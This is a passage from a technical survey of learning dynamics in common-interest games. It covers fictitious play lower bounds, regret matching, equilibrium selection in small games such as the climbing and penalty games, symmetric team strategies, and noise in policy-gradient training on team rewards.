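The actor's rule resembles fictitious play, which leads to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and, as Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996, in common-interest games. Donmez and colleagues show that their dynamics converge with probability one to an approximate equilibrium in zero-sum games with two agents and in common-interest games with any number of agents.

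The common-interest proof was harder. In a zero-sum game, every state has a single minimax value, and an error in the estimated future values shrinks by a factor of γ whenever the agents recalculate. Common-interest games lack this property, because a small change in the estimates can move the agents to a different equilibrium with a very different value. Donmez and colleagues instead showed that the estimated values are almost monotone, since each agent keeps moving towards actions that it rates more highly. Later estimates can fall below earlier ones only by amounts that shrink to zero, so the estimates must converge. The proof requires conditions on the step sizes that the zero-sum proof does not.

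For gradient methods, common-interest games are easier to analyse than zero-sum games. Donmez and colleagues point out that zero-sum games with states have no potential function for the agents to climb, so the gradient methods that converge there often need some coordination between the agents or a different step size for each. In common-interest games, simultaneous and independent gradient steps are enough. Which kind of game is easier to analyse therefore depends on whether the proof relies on a rising payoff or a shrinking error.

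Both of the new convergence theorems assume that every state can be reached from every other in a single step, whatever the agents do, which is not true of a robot crossing a room. They guarantee only that an agent could gain at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward by switching, where ε is now the fraction of random actions. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and agents act at random 1% of the time, this bound is 2 when γ = 0.9, on a scale of values from −10 to 10. When γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because values then range from −100 to 100. The theorems also describe only what happens in the limit, with no bound on how many rounds the agents need to get there.

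## Lower bounds: how slow learning can be when interests coincide

Learners that are proven to reach an equilibrium eventually can still take a very long time to get there. For some well-known learning rules, the time can grow faster than exponentially with the number of actions. The oldest of these rules is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949 as a way to compute equilibria. In each round, each player best-responds to the other's average past play, which means picking the action that would have earned the most in total against the other's actions so far.

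Suppose one player of the common-interest two-option game starts with A and the other with B. Each then plays the best reply to the other's first move, so they swap actions and earn nothing again. By the third round, each has seen the other play A once and B once. Against that history A would have earned 2 and B only 1, so both choose A and stay there.

Under fictitious play, the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in both kinds of game. Julia Robinson proved this for two-player zero-sum games in 1951, and Monderer and Shapley proved it for common-interest games 45 years later. Fictitious play can fail to converge in other games. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a variation on rock-paper-scissors, found by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, that belongs to neither class and in which fictitious play never converges to an equilibrium.

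### A spiral of rising payoffs

Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, constructed a family of common-interest games in which fictitious play is extremely slow. The version with six actions per player is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
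| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers from 1 to 11 form a spiral from the bottom-left corner to the centre. Each step stays in the same row or column, so one player can make it alone and raise the payoff by 1. The two players alternate steps. The only equilibrium, pure or mixed, is the cell that pays 11, so the players can't settle on a worse one. A planner who could see the whole table would find this cell immediately.

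Players who start in the corner visit every step of the spiral. With ties going to the lower-numbered action, their progress is:

| Payoff | First round | Rounds spent there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 11 | 27 |
| 5 | 38 | 136 |
| 6 | 174 | 816 |
| 7 | 990 | 5,713 |
| 8 | 6,703 | 45,703 |
| 9 | 52,406 | 411,328 |
| 10 | 463,734 | 4,113,280 |
| 11 | 4,577,014 | all later rounds |

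The first seven lines match an experiment by Panageas and colleagues on the 4×4 version, in which the players reach the highest payoff, 7, in round 990.

The delay comes from the second player comparing the columns' total payoffs over the whole history, as the fourth stage shows. The first player has just moved to row 5, and the second is in column 6, for a payoff of 4. Column 2 would now yield 5. But the first player spent the previous nine rounds in row 1, where column 6 yields 3 and column 2 yields 0, so column 6 is ahead by 27. Column 2 closes the gap by only 1 per round, so the second player takes 27 rounds to switch.

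The same calculation works at every stage. If Tₖ is the number of rounds spent at payoff k, then

Tₖ = (k − 1)(Tₖ₋₁ + Tₖ₋₂),

plus one round if the player stays put when the totals tie. From the third stage on, each stage outlasts all the earlier ones together. The factorials k! satisfy the same equation, so the stages grow at a factorial rate. Other ways of breaking ties change the total for the 6×6 game but always leave it above 2.5 million rounds.

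For n actions per player, Panageas and colleagues proved a lower bound of order 4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴ rounds. For n = 20 this is about 3 × 10³⁰, constants aside, which would take over 90 trillion years at a billion rounds per second. The proof uses loose estimates, and computing its recursion directly gives about 6 × 10⁴⁴ rounds. If the players choose their first actions at random, they start in the corner with probability 1/n², so for n = 20 the lower bound on the expected time is 400 times smaller, which is still about 7 × 10²⁷ rounds.

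The players earn more as they go. In the 6×6 game, they earn 10 out of a possible 11 for nine-tenths of the rounds before they reach the maximum, so they lose little payoff in that last stage. But in the 20×20 game, they need more than 10¹⁷ rounds to earn even half the maximum.

### Fictitious play in zero-sum games

Fictitious play can also be slow in zero-sum games. Robinson's argument implies that for two players with n actions each, the gap from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(2n−2)) after t rounds. For n = 20, halving this bound takes about 275 billion times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was t^(−1/2), at which halving the gap would take only four times as many.

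*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted one form of this conjecture. In its game, one player tries to match the other's action and the other tries to avoid a match. Fictitious play often produces ties there, and if an adversary breaks them to slow the players down, the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n). This result depends on the adversary, since *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proved that fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate in the same game if the players break ties by a fixed order of priority.

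The spiral is slow even without adversarial tie-breaking, which Panageas and colleagues noted in 2023 as a difference from zero-sum games. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, narrowed that difference by finding a zero-sum game with ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap to equilibrium still shrinks only as t^(−1/3).

Wang's game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, two players who start alike repeat one action for 1 round, the next for 3, the next for 5 and so on, and their gap after t rounds is about 4/(3√t). The links make the players spend a long block of rounds in one copy before moving to the next, and they cancel much of the progress from earlier blocks.

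In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) turned this into a recursive construction. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they gave a zero-sum game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after a set first move. So no single negative power of t bounds the gap in every zero-sum game. In the game with 20 actions per player, halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds, and in the game with 76 it takes 256 times as many. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

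Fictitious play is therefore slow in the worst case in both classes, whether or not ties occur, but the known result for common-interest games is much stronger. In the spiral, the wait grows factorially with the number of actions. The zero-sum theorem describes how the gap shrinks within each game. Its constants depend on the game, and its exponent falls only with the square root of the number of actions. Nobody yet knows whether fictitious play can be as slow in zero-sum games without ties as it is with Daskalakis and Pan's adversary.

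In zero-sum games, too, players can take exponential time to use an equilibrium action, according to a 2010 proof cited in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026). That result did not refute Karlin's conjecture, because players can come close to equilibrium in terms of payoffs while still using non-equilibrium actions.

### Why plain regret matching stalls

The slowness of fictitious play matters little in two-player zero-sum games, because low-regret rules such as Hedge and regret matching find an equilibrium quickly. But in common-interest games, some of those rules are as slow as fictitious play.

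Plain regret matching scores actions as regret matching+ does, but lets the scores fall below zero. The player uses only actions with positive scores. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2025 that, on a variant of the spiral with m actions per player, plain regret matching needs m^Ω(m) rounds to come within 1/(2m) of equilibrium, where Ω(m) means at least a constant times m. For a spiral with 20 rows and columns, their inequalities give at least 36!/2³⁵ rounds, or about 10³¹.

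The action a player needs for the next step of the spiral would have earned nothing in the earlier stages, so its score fell in every round by whatever the player was earning. When the partner's move makes it the best action, it earns only slightly more than the current one, so its score recovers slowly. If the score is −1,000 and the advantage is 1 per round, the player ignores the action for another 1,000 rounds. No other action offers an improvement during that time, so neither player changes anything. At each stage, the next useful action starts with a much lower score than the previous one did.

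Scores in regret matching+ never fall below zero, so a newly useful action gets a positive score after one round. On the 6×6 matrix above, two players who start in the corner with scores of zero and update simultaneously both choose the best cell with certainty by round 43. Plain regret matching takes millions of rounds on the same matrix. In zero-sum games, the two rules have the same standard guarantees, although regret matching+ usually performs much better in practice.

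Learning can be this slow even when both players start by giving every action the same probability, as many programs do. Anagnostides and colleagues showed this by adding as many extra actions as the spiral already had, with payoffs chosen so that after one uniformly random round only the first action has a positive score. Both players then switch to it and enter the spiral at the beginning.

### Low regret long before equilibrium

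Plain regret matching keeps regret low even while it is stuck. In the last stage of the 6×6 spiral, both players earn 10 in every round, and the second player could earn 11, the best outcome in the game, by switching to column 4. But regret compares the player's earnings with those of one fixed action over the whole history. Playing column 4 would have earned nothing in all the earlier stages, so for most of the wait the player has earned more than column 4 would have brought in total, and has no regret about it.

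Low regret does guarantee a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that in a class of two-player potential games, regret matching comes within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium in about 1/ε² rounds but takes exponentially many rounds in 1/ε to come within ε of a Nash equilibrium. The faster rate applies to the players' joint play averaged over time, while the slower one applies to the strategies they are using in a given round.

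In two-player zero-sum games, low regret brings the players' average strategies close to a Nash equilibrium, so about 1/ε² rounds are enough to achieve both. This is the clearest evidence that learning can be slower in common-interest games. It applies only to the third meaning of "harder", the speed of separate learning, and only to some learning rules.

### Rules that remember too much

Hedge is one of the follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms, which choose the strategy with the highest total past payoff minus a penalty on extreme strategies. In 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, for any penalty that treats all actions alike, these algorithms can need 2^Ω(m log m) rounds to come close to equilibrium in a common-interest game with m actions per player, even if the learning rate shrinks over time.

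Hedge sets each action's probability according to its total past payoff. With a learning rate of 0.1, an action that is 1,000 behind in total payoff has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰ relative to the leading action. If it then starts earning 1 more per round than the leading action, it needs about 1,000 rounds to catch up. Projected gradient ascent doesn't have this problem, because it cuts a bad action's probability to exactly zero and keeps no record of how bad the action was, so the probability can rise as soon as the action becomes worthwhile. Anagnostides and colleagues note that memory causes a similar problem in zero-sum games, where Cai and co-authors found in 2024 that it slows the convergence of players' current strategies under some optimistic rules.

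Anagnostides and colleagues proved that if players take turns, and each changes strategy only when the change gains at least ε, any low-regret rule comes within 2ε of equilibrium in a number of rounds at most exponential in 1/ε². This guarantee is very weak, but the spiral shows that no general guarantee can be much better.

More players can make fictitious play slower still, even with two actions each. The joint actions of n such players correspond to the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and a player who changes action moves the group along an edge. Anagnostides and colleagues use a path through the cube, called a snake, that never returns to a neighbour of a corner it has already left. Every player's payoff is 1 at the first corner, 2 at the second and so on, and 0 off the path. No player can skip ahead alone, so the group has to visit every corner of the snake.

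The longest snakes contain a fixed fraction of the cube's 2ⁿ corners, and the time spent at each corner again grows factorially, so the total time is doubly exponential in the number of players. With seven players, a coordinator could try all 128 joint actions, but a snake through them can have 50 steps, and fictitious play would need more than 10⁶² rounds to reach the end.

### From built games to typical ones

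These games are designed to make learning slow, and most common-interest games are very different. Suppose independent random payoffs fill an n×n table. A player's best reply leads to the largest entry in a row or column. That entry is also the largest in the crossing column or row with probability n/(2n − 1), slightly more than half, and then the players have reached an equilibrium. The 20×20 spiral needs 38 consecutive improving moves, which is extremely unlikely in a random table.

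Learning has also been faster in tests on practical problems than in the worst case. Besides the benchmarks on which regret matching+ did well, Anagnostides and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported fast convergence in a class of congestion games. But such tests cannot rule out slow cases. Experiments had long suggested that Karlin's rate held in zero-sum games, until Wang constructed a game in which it did not.

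A slow game can also stay slow when its payoffs change slightly. If every entry of the 6×6 matrix changed by up to 0.01, players who start in the corner would still wait more than a million rounds, because the payoff differences that drive the spiral are much larger than 0.01. Engineers could encounter similarly slow learning if a task rewards a long series of small improvements that agents have to make in turn, and each improvement is worthless until the previous one is in place.

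A guarantee of exponential convergence in almost every game does not rule out such a delay. Swenson and Kar (2017), in *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, proved that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges exponentially fast in almost every potential game, from almost every starting point. Their theorem covers the spiral. But continuous time here is the logarithm of the number of rounds, so 6 × 10⁴⁴ rounds take only about 103 units of time. The theorem also describes how fast play approaches equilibrium in the long run, but gives no common limit on how long players take to get near it.

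## Small-game studies: which equilibrium the learners reach

In the common-interest two-option game, the players' starting point determines whether they end up with a payoff of 2 or 1. Suppose each player continuously follows its own payoff gradient, with projection keeping its probability of choosing A between 0 and 1. These probabilities, p and q, then change at the rates 3q − 1 and 3p − 1. Adding the rates shows that p + q moves away from 2/3 and never crosses it. Players who start with p + q above 2/3 therefore both end up playing A, for a payoff of 2, while those who start below it both end up playing B, for a payoff of 1.

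The starting points that lead to an outcome form its basin of attraction. In the square of all pairs (p, q), the basin of B is a triangle with two sides of length 2/3, so its area is 2/9. Players who start at uniformly random probabilities reach the worse equilibrium about 22% of the time. The share also depends on the learning rule. Under replicator dynamics, the boundary between the basins is a curve instead of a straight line, and B attracts about 26% of starting points.

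Neither player can leave B on its own, because every step towards A lowers the payoff while the partner stays at B. Their probabilities of playing A would have to sum to more than 2/3 before following the gradient led them to A.

A larger payoff at A makes this failure rarer. If the payoff for both players choosing A were 1,000 instead of 2, only about two in a million starting points would lead to B. As long as the payoff for a mismatch is exactly zero, players who start at random lose on average at most about 11% of the best payoff, whatever the payoffs at A and B. Penalties for mismatches make the failure more common. If each mismatch in the original game had a payoff of −10, the basin of B would grow from 22% to 46% of the square.

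### When exploration hides the best action

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied two games with such penalties. In their climbing game, agent A picks the column, agent B picks the row, and both receive the entry:

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

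The highest payoff is 11, but agents rarely get it while they are still exploring. Against a partner who picks each action equally often, agent A's actions a0, a1 and a2 earn average payoffs of −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, and agent B's three actions earn −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore learn to prefer their third action, and they settle for a while on the cell with a payoff of 5.

They then move part of the way toward the best cell. While A keeps choosing a2, B discovers that b1 yields 6. Once B has switched, A discovers that a1 yields 7. They stop there because if either agent tries its first action alone, the payoff drops from 7 to −30. Even agents who had found the best cell could move away from it again. If B chose b0 most of the time but explored its other actions in more than about 35% of rounds, A would get a higher average payoff from a2 than from a0.

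In the penalty game, k is zero or negative:

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **b1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **b2** | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, a0 and a2 each earn (10 + k)/3 on average, while a1, the safe middle action, earns 2/3. So a1 looks better when k is below −8. With k = −100, the agents almost always end up with a payoff of 2. Claus and Boutilier found that the agents reached a payoff of 10 more often as k approached zero.

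Seeing what their partners did may do little to help agents avoid this mistake. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners, who record only the average reward of each of their own actions, with joint-action learners, who observe the partner and estimate the payoff of every pair of actions. In a simple game that paid 10 for a match and 0 otherwise, the joint-action learners coordinated only slightly faster. They valued each of their own actions by averaging its estimated payoffs, weighted by how often the partner had played each action. An independent learner gets roughly the same value by averaging its rewards, so the extra information hardly affects what the agent does.

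Both kinds of learner converge to an equilibrium if they explore less and less over time, but not necessarily to the best one. Claus and Boutilier also tried having joint-action learners use their knowledge to rate each action by the highest payoff it could produce if the partner chose a suitable action. This did badly in the penalty game with k = −10, because a0 and a2 were both rated 10 and the agents often chose different ones. Agents did better when they averaged this optimistic rating with the ordinary expected payoff, getting the payoff of 10 every time in preliminary tests.

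### Teams that share one strategy

The penalty game has two equally good outcomes, and the agents have to settle on the same one. In other tasks the agents have to do different things, as when the two robots have to use different doors. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) give the example of two self-driving taxis in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. One group of passengers needs to go home and another to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they both drive to the same place.

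If the taxis drive to work with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is 1 + p + q − 2pq. If both must use the same probability, they do best at 1/2, where the expected payoff is 1.5. Both choosing 1/2 is a Nash equilibrium, because when one taxi does so, the other's expected payoff is 1.5 whatever it does.

Emmons and colleagues proved this for every common-interest game in which the players are interchangeable and all use the same mixed strategy. If no small change to the shared strategy raises the payoff, then no single player can raise it by changing strategy alone, however large the change.

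To prove this, suppose that one of m interchangeable players could gain g by switching to some action. Let all m players choose that action with a small extra probability ε. With probability close to mε, exactly one player's behaviour changes, and the team gains g whichever player it is. The chance that two or more players change is at most m²ε²/2, so however much the team might lose in that case, a small enough ε makes the expected gain larger than the expected loss. The players could then have improved their payoff while keeping identical strategies, which contradicts the assumption that they could not.

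A shared strategy can be an equilibrium without being the best one. If both groups of passengers were so large that each needed both taxis, the team would earn 1 when the taxis went to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins would still be an equilibrium, but it would be the worst strategy the taxis could share.

The theorem also holds approximately when each player's payoff differs from the common one by up to ε, because nobody can then gain more than 2ε by switching.

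How much a team loses by sharing a strategy depends on which players have to share it. In another example, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, and each holds either food or drink. Guests at each corner can reach their own butler and the two neighbouring ones. Each corner adds 2 to the team's score if its guests can get both food and drink, 1 if they can get only drink, and 0 if they can't get drink. If all four butlers must use the same strategy, their best one is for each to hold food with probability 0.41, which gives an expected total of about 6.6. If only diagonally opposite butlers must match, one pair can hold food and the other drink, which gives the maximum of 8.

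### Stable against one player, unstable against two

Neither taxi can raise the payoff by abandoning the coin toss alone, but the two can raise it together. If one raises its probability of driving to work by t and the other lowers it by t, the payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.5 + 2t². Emmons and colleagues show that, except in degenerate games where certain payoffs tie exactly, a locally optimal shared strategy stays locally optimal when players can jointly change their strategies in different ways if and only if it is deterministic.

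The reason is that at a deterministic equilibrium, a small deviation by one player lowers the payoff in proportion to its probability ε, while any gain from two players deviating together is proportional to ε². When ε is small, the loss is larger than the gain. A player who randomizes, by contrast, is indifferent between the actions in use, so deviating alone to one of them leaves the payoff unchanged. Only the effects of joint deviations remain, and since these are not all zero, some combination of deviations raises the payoff.

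A deterministic shared strategy can be both stable and sensible. Suppose ten robots earn 1 if all choose a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. If robots with a common strategy aim for the larger reward, they do best by choosing b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, but this succeeds only 39% of the time, so they earn far more by all choosing a.

To see how often each case occurs, Emmons and colleagues generated test games with a program called GAMUT. In the random games, GAMUT draws every payoff between −100 and 100. In the coordination games, players get a positive payoff when they all choose the same action and a negative one otherwise. The researchers generated 100 games of each type for every combination of two to five players and two to five actions. They searched each game for the best shared strategy 20 times from random starting points,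 ten times with replicator dynamics and ten with a standard optimization program. Because the true optimum is NP-hard to compute, they treated the best of the 20 results as the optimum.

| | 2 players, 2 actions | 2 players, 5 actions | 5 players, 2 actions | 5 players, 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games whose best shared strategy is mixed | 36% | 50% | 45% | 47% |
| Replicator runs that find the best result, random games | 93% | 65% | 69% | 30% |
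| Replicator runs that find the best result, coordination games | 58% | 33% | 51% | 24% |

Across all sizes, the best shared strategy was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of the random games. It was never mixed in the coordination games, where matching is always best.

The coordination games show how little local search can help with choosing an equilibrium. A blind guess among the matching outcomes finds the best one 50% of the time with two actions and 20% of the time with five. A single run with five players did only slightly better, at 51% and 24%. With restarts, the best of ten runs matched the best known result at least 87% of the time, at every size and in both types of game. But restarting requires someone to compare the runs and tell every agent which one to keep.

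### Copies of one neural network

Engineers often train one neural network and install a copy in every agent. If the agents start in the same conditions, they are in the same position as the taxis. Suppose training brings the shared network to a local optimum in the space of mixed strategies. By the theorem of Emmons and colleagues, training one copy further while freezing the others cannot raise the team's payoff, so any improvement requires changing at least two copies.

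Letting all the copies adapt separately is also risky. Emmons and colleagues took the random games with unstable optima and added tiny differences between the players' payoffs, chosen to do the most damage. They then let every player switch at once to its best reply. In the taxi game, for example, both taxis might now slightly prefer driving to work, and if both did, the payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1. In the random games, the average loss ranged from 56% to 90%, depending on the game's size.

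Copies of one network can still act differently if they observe different things. In another example, two robots want a resource that only one can use. It is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to a robot with low need, and each robot knows only its own need. If both act cautiously, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one acts aggressively, it takes the resource, but if both do, they destroy it. The best shared policy is to be aggressive one time in six when need is high and never when need is low. It earns about 5.04 on average (the paper's figure of 4.28 comes from an arithmetic error). If the robots could have different policies, and only one of them was ever aggressive, they would earn 5.25.

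Engineers can also remove the symmetry by giving each agent an identifying number as an input. One network can then learn to send taxi 1 home and taxi 2 to work.

The theorem applies less directly to neural networks than to small games. It assumes that agents can shift a little probability onto any single action, which is impossible, for example, if a network outputs the centre of a bell curve over steering angles. Engineers also usually can't check whether training has reached a local optimum, and getting very close to one may take too long, since finding symmetric equilibria is CLS-complete.

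### The price of reaching the best equilibrium

In a small game without noise, agents can find the best outcome quickly by acting at random for an agreed number of rounds, with each remembering what it did in the round with the highest payoff. Because they share a payoff, they all remember the same round and can return to its joint action. In the climbing game, each random round has a one in nine chance of reaching the best joint action. The agents in the experiments above fail because they average their rewards, which mixes the payoff from the best outcome with the payoffs from mismatches.

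Noise spoils this method because a lucky draw can make a poor outcome look best, and agents whose rewards have separate noise may remember different rounds. Wang and Sandholm's *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (2002) gave the first algorithm that reaches an optimal equilibrium with probability one in any common-interest game with states, even with noisy rewards. One of its examples has three players with three actions each. They earn 10 if all choose the same action, 5 if all choose different actions, and −20 if exactly two match. When all three actions differ, a player who switches alone always matches one of the others, which lowers the reward from 5 to −20.

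The agents estimate the value of every joint action and then play a virtual game in which the best joint actions pay 1 and all others pay 0. In the virtual version of the two-option game, a player whose partner chooses B gets 0 from either action. The players therefore have no reason to stay at B, and they drift until they both try A. Each agent best-responds to a random sample of recent play, and a tie-breaking rule keeps the group at an optimal outcome once they find one. While the estimates are still rough, the agents treat every joint action within a margin of the best as optimal. This margin shrinks more slowly than the errors in the estimates, so in the long run only the truly optimal actions remain.

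The drawback is that every agent has to observe what all the others do and keep an estimate for every joint action. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, agents see only the common state and their own actions and costs, and they still converge, in a probabilistic sense, to the team's best policy.

*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) assumes even less, since its agents know only their own actions and payoffs and don't communicate. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent repeats its usual action, except that with a tiny probability εᶜ it tries another, where c is larger than the number of agents. If its action or payoff changes, it accepts the new action and payoff u as its standard with probability ε^(1−u), and otherwise becomes discontent. A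 discontent agent acts at random until it accepts an outcome by the same formula.

In a common-interest game, n discontent agents all accept an outcome at the same time with probability ε^(n(1−u)), where u is their shared payoff, so they are most likely to accept the best outcome. If the two-option game pays 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, and ε = 0.01, the two agents accept A with probability 0.16 and B with probability 0.004, which makes A 40 times as likely to be accepted. Leaving either outcome takes one rare experiment. As ε shrinks, the agents therefore spend almost all their time at the best outcome.

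The proof requires that every group of agents can always affect the payoff of someone outside it. A team that earns nothing whenever one member is absent violates this condition, because the others cannot affect anyone's payoff while that member is absent.

These agents need little information but a lot of time. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, tested the rule on a game with ten agents, two actions each and random individual payoffs. Even with the best ε tested, the agents were rarely at the optimum during 10¹⁰ rounds, and their total payoff averaged about 11% below it. Small values of ε could not help because a content agent experiments with probability εᶜ. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, that is less than once in 10¹⁰ rounds on average.

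Kiremitci and colleagues shorten the process by letting each agent broadcast one bit per round. For the first K rounds, the agents act at random, and any agent whose payoff u is above a set threshold sends a 1 with probability ε^(1−u). Each agent counts how often everyone sent a 1 when it played each of its actions. After K rounds, it commits to the action with the highest count. The best joint action produces unanimous 1s most often, so if ε is small enough, each agent's highest count is for its part in that joint action.

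They prove a bound on regret, which here means the total shortfall from always playing the best joint action, a more demanding standard than the regret in earlier sections. For T rounds in total, the agents explore for

K = ln(4MTξ²) / (2ξ²)

rounds, where M is the number of joint actions that meet every agent's threshold and ξ measures how clearly the best one stands out in the counts. Expected regret then grows only in proportion to log T.

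But the constant can be enormous. In the two-option game with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4, about 4,000 exploratory rounds out of a million are enough if the agents ignore mismatches and choose ε well. For ten agents with two actions each, a best common payoff of 0.9 and a second-best of 0.88, the formula requires more than 10⁴⁴ rounds if the thresholds exclude nothing, although a coordinator could try every joint action in 1,024 rounds. The bound is pessimistic, and in simulations with ten agents the method found the optimum when ε was small and exploration was long.

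The proof also requires a unique best outcome. In the penalty game, a0 and a2 would get about the same count, as would b0 and b2, so the agents could commit to a mismatched pair, such as a0 with b2, and earn k from then on. Agents that can observe the joint action avoid this problem.

A later paper, *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026), extends the method to games with states. Regret is again logarithmic, apart from approximation errors. The agents explore whole policies instead of single actions, and even with only two actions in each of 20 states, an agent has about a million deterministic policies.

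Kiremitci and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, drop the assumption that every agent receives every bit. Agents pass tables of recent bits to their neighbours over links that sometimes fail. In simulations with seven agents and 2,187 joint actions, the group came close to the highest total payoff within a million rounds, enough to try each joint action over 450 times. Selecting the best equilibrium, rather than the best outcome of any kind, took longer because each agent also had to test whether it could gain by switching actions. That simulation ran for 250 million rounds. These tests cause a small loss in every exploratory round and bias the agents' estimates, so the regret bound contains a term proportional to T as well as one proportional to log T.

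Random noise can also help learners escape a poor equilibrium, as it does in log-linear learning. In *Langevin Multiplicative Weights Update with Applications in Polynomial Portfolio Management*, Feng, Wang and Xie (2025) add noise scaled to the geometry of the simplex to linear multiplicative weights. They prove that the method comes close to the global optimum on average, assuming the optimum lies in the interior of the simplices, where every action has positive probability.

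Common-interest games rarely satisfy that assumption, because they always have a best outcome in pure strategies, which lies at a corner. In the two-option game, this is the only best outcome. Feng and colleagues tested the method on share portfolios and artificial functions, where it did better than ordinary multiplicative weights, but they did not test it on games. It is still unknown whether the method can reliably move a team from B to A.

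### From small tables to large tasks

One small example can prove that a kind of failure exists. The two-option game shows that common-interest games can be harder in the fourth sense, the quality of the equilibrium reached, because learners can settle on a worse equilibrium and two-player zero-sum games don't have one. In a small game, a researcher can also calculate exactly what each action earns against an exploring partner and see why agents abandon the best one.

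The percentages are much less informative about large tasks because they depend on how the researcher draws the payoffs and starting points. The same game generator produced unstable optima in up to 60% of one type of game and in none of another, and a mismatch penalty doubled the size of B's basin. Real tasks are not random draws from either type. Neural networks also don't start from uniformly random mixed strategies, and a single update to their weights changes what they do in many situations at once. That could help agents avoid a poor equilibrium or lead them to one, and results from games with four or nine cells can't show which is more common.

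## Training neural networks on a team reward

In the small games, a learner stores one probability for each action. A robot or a video-game character meets too many situations to store separate probabilities for each one, so engineers give it a neural network that takes in what it observes and outputs a probability for each action. After each episode, the training program makes the actions taken more likely if the episode earned more reward than expected, and less likely if it earned less.

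The agent therefore now has only a noisy estimate of its payoff gradient, computed from sampled episodes. Its environment also keeps changing, because its teammates are learning and exploring at the same time. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta et al., 2020) points out that an agent learning independently can't always tell a teammate's exploration from a chance event. But opponents in a zero-sum game also learn and explore, so a changing environment doesn't by itself make common-interest games harder.

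A shared reward adds the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each agent contributed. If one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, both receive the same reward. Du and colleagues therefore consider individual rewards easier to learn from.

### How teammates add noise

Suppose n agents each choose A or B, and the team earns one point for every agent that chooses A. The team does best when every agent chooses A, but the agents have to discover this from the team's score. Each starts by choosing A half the time.

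A standard policy-gradient method multiplies two numbers after each episode. One is the team's reward minus its expected value, n/2. The other shows how the agent's parameter, here the log-odds of choosing A, affects the probability of the action it took. Call this number s. It is +1/2 if the agent chose A and −1/2 if it chose B. The reward minus n/2 happens to equal s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ, so the first agent's gradient estimate is

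s₁(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) = 1/4 + s₁(s₂ + … + sₙ).

The 1/4 is the true gradient. The rest is noise from the teammates' choices, with mean zero and standard deviation √(n − 1)/4. The noise is therefore √(n − 1) times as large as the true gradient, or three times with ten agents and ten times with 101. Averaging over episodes reduces the noise, but bringing it down to a tenth of the true gradient takes 100(n − 1) episodes, which is 900 for ten agents and 10,000 for 101.

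*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) describes the same problem in neural-network experiments. Agents that learned directly from the team reward did poorly. According to the paper, larger teams would probably confuse them more, because most of the rewards each agent sees come from other agents' actions.

With only two players, this noise is no worse in a common-interest game than in a zero-sum game. In the zero-sum version of the two-option game, the second player's reward is the first player's with the sign reversed, so the noise is the same size. Two-player zero-sum games avoid the credit assignment problem of large teams because they have only two players.

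### Counterfactual baselines

A central program can train agents that must act separately, an arrangement called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the program has access to the full state and every agent's action.

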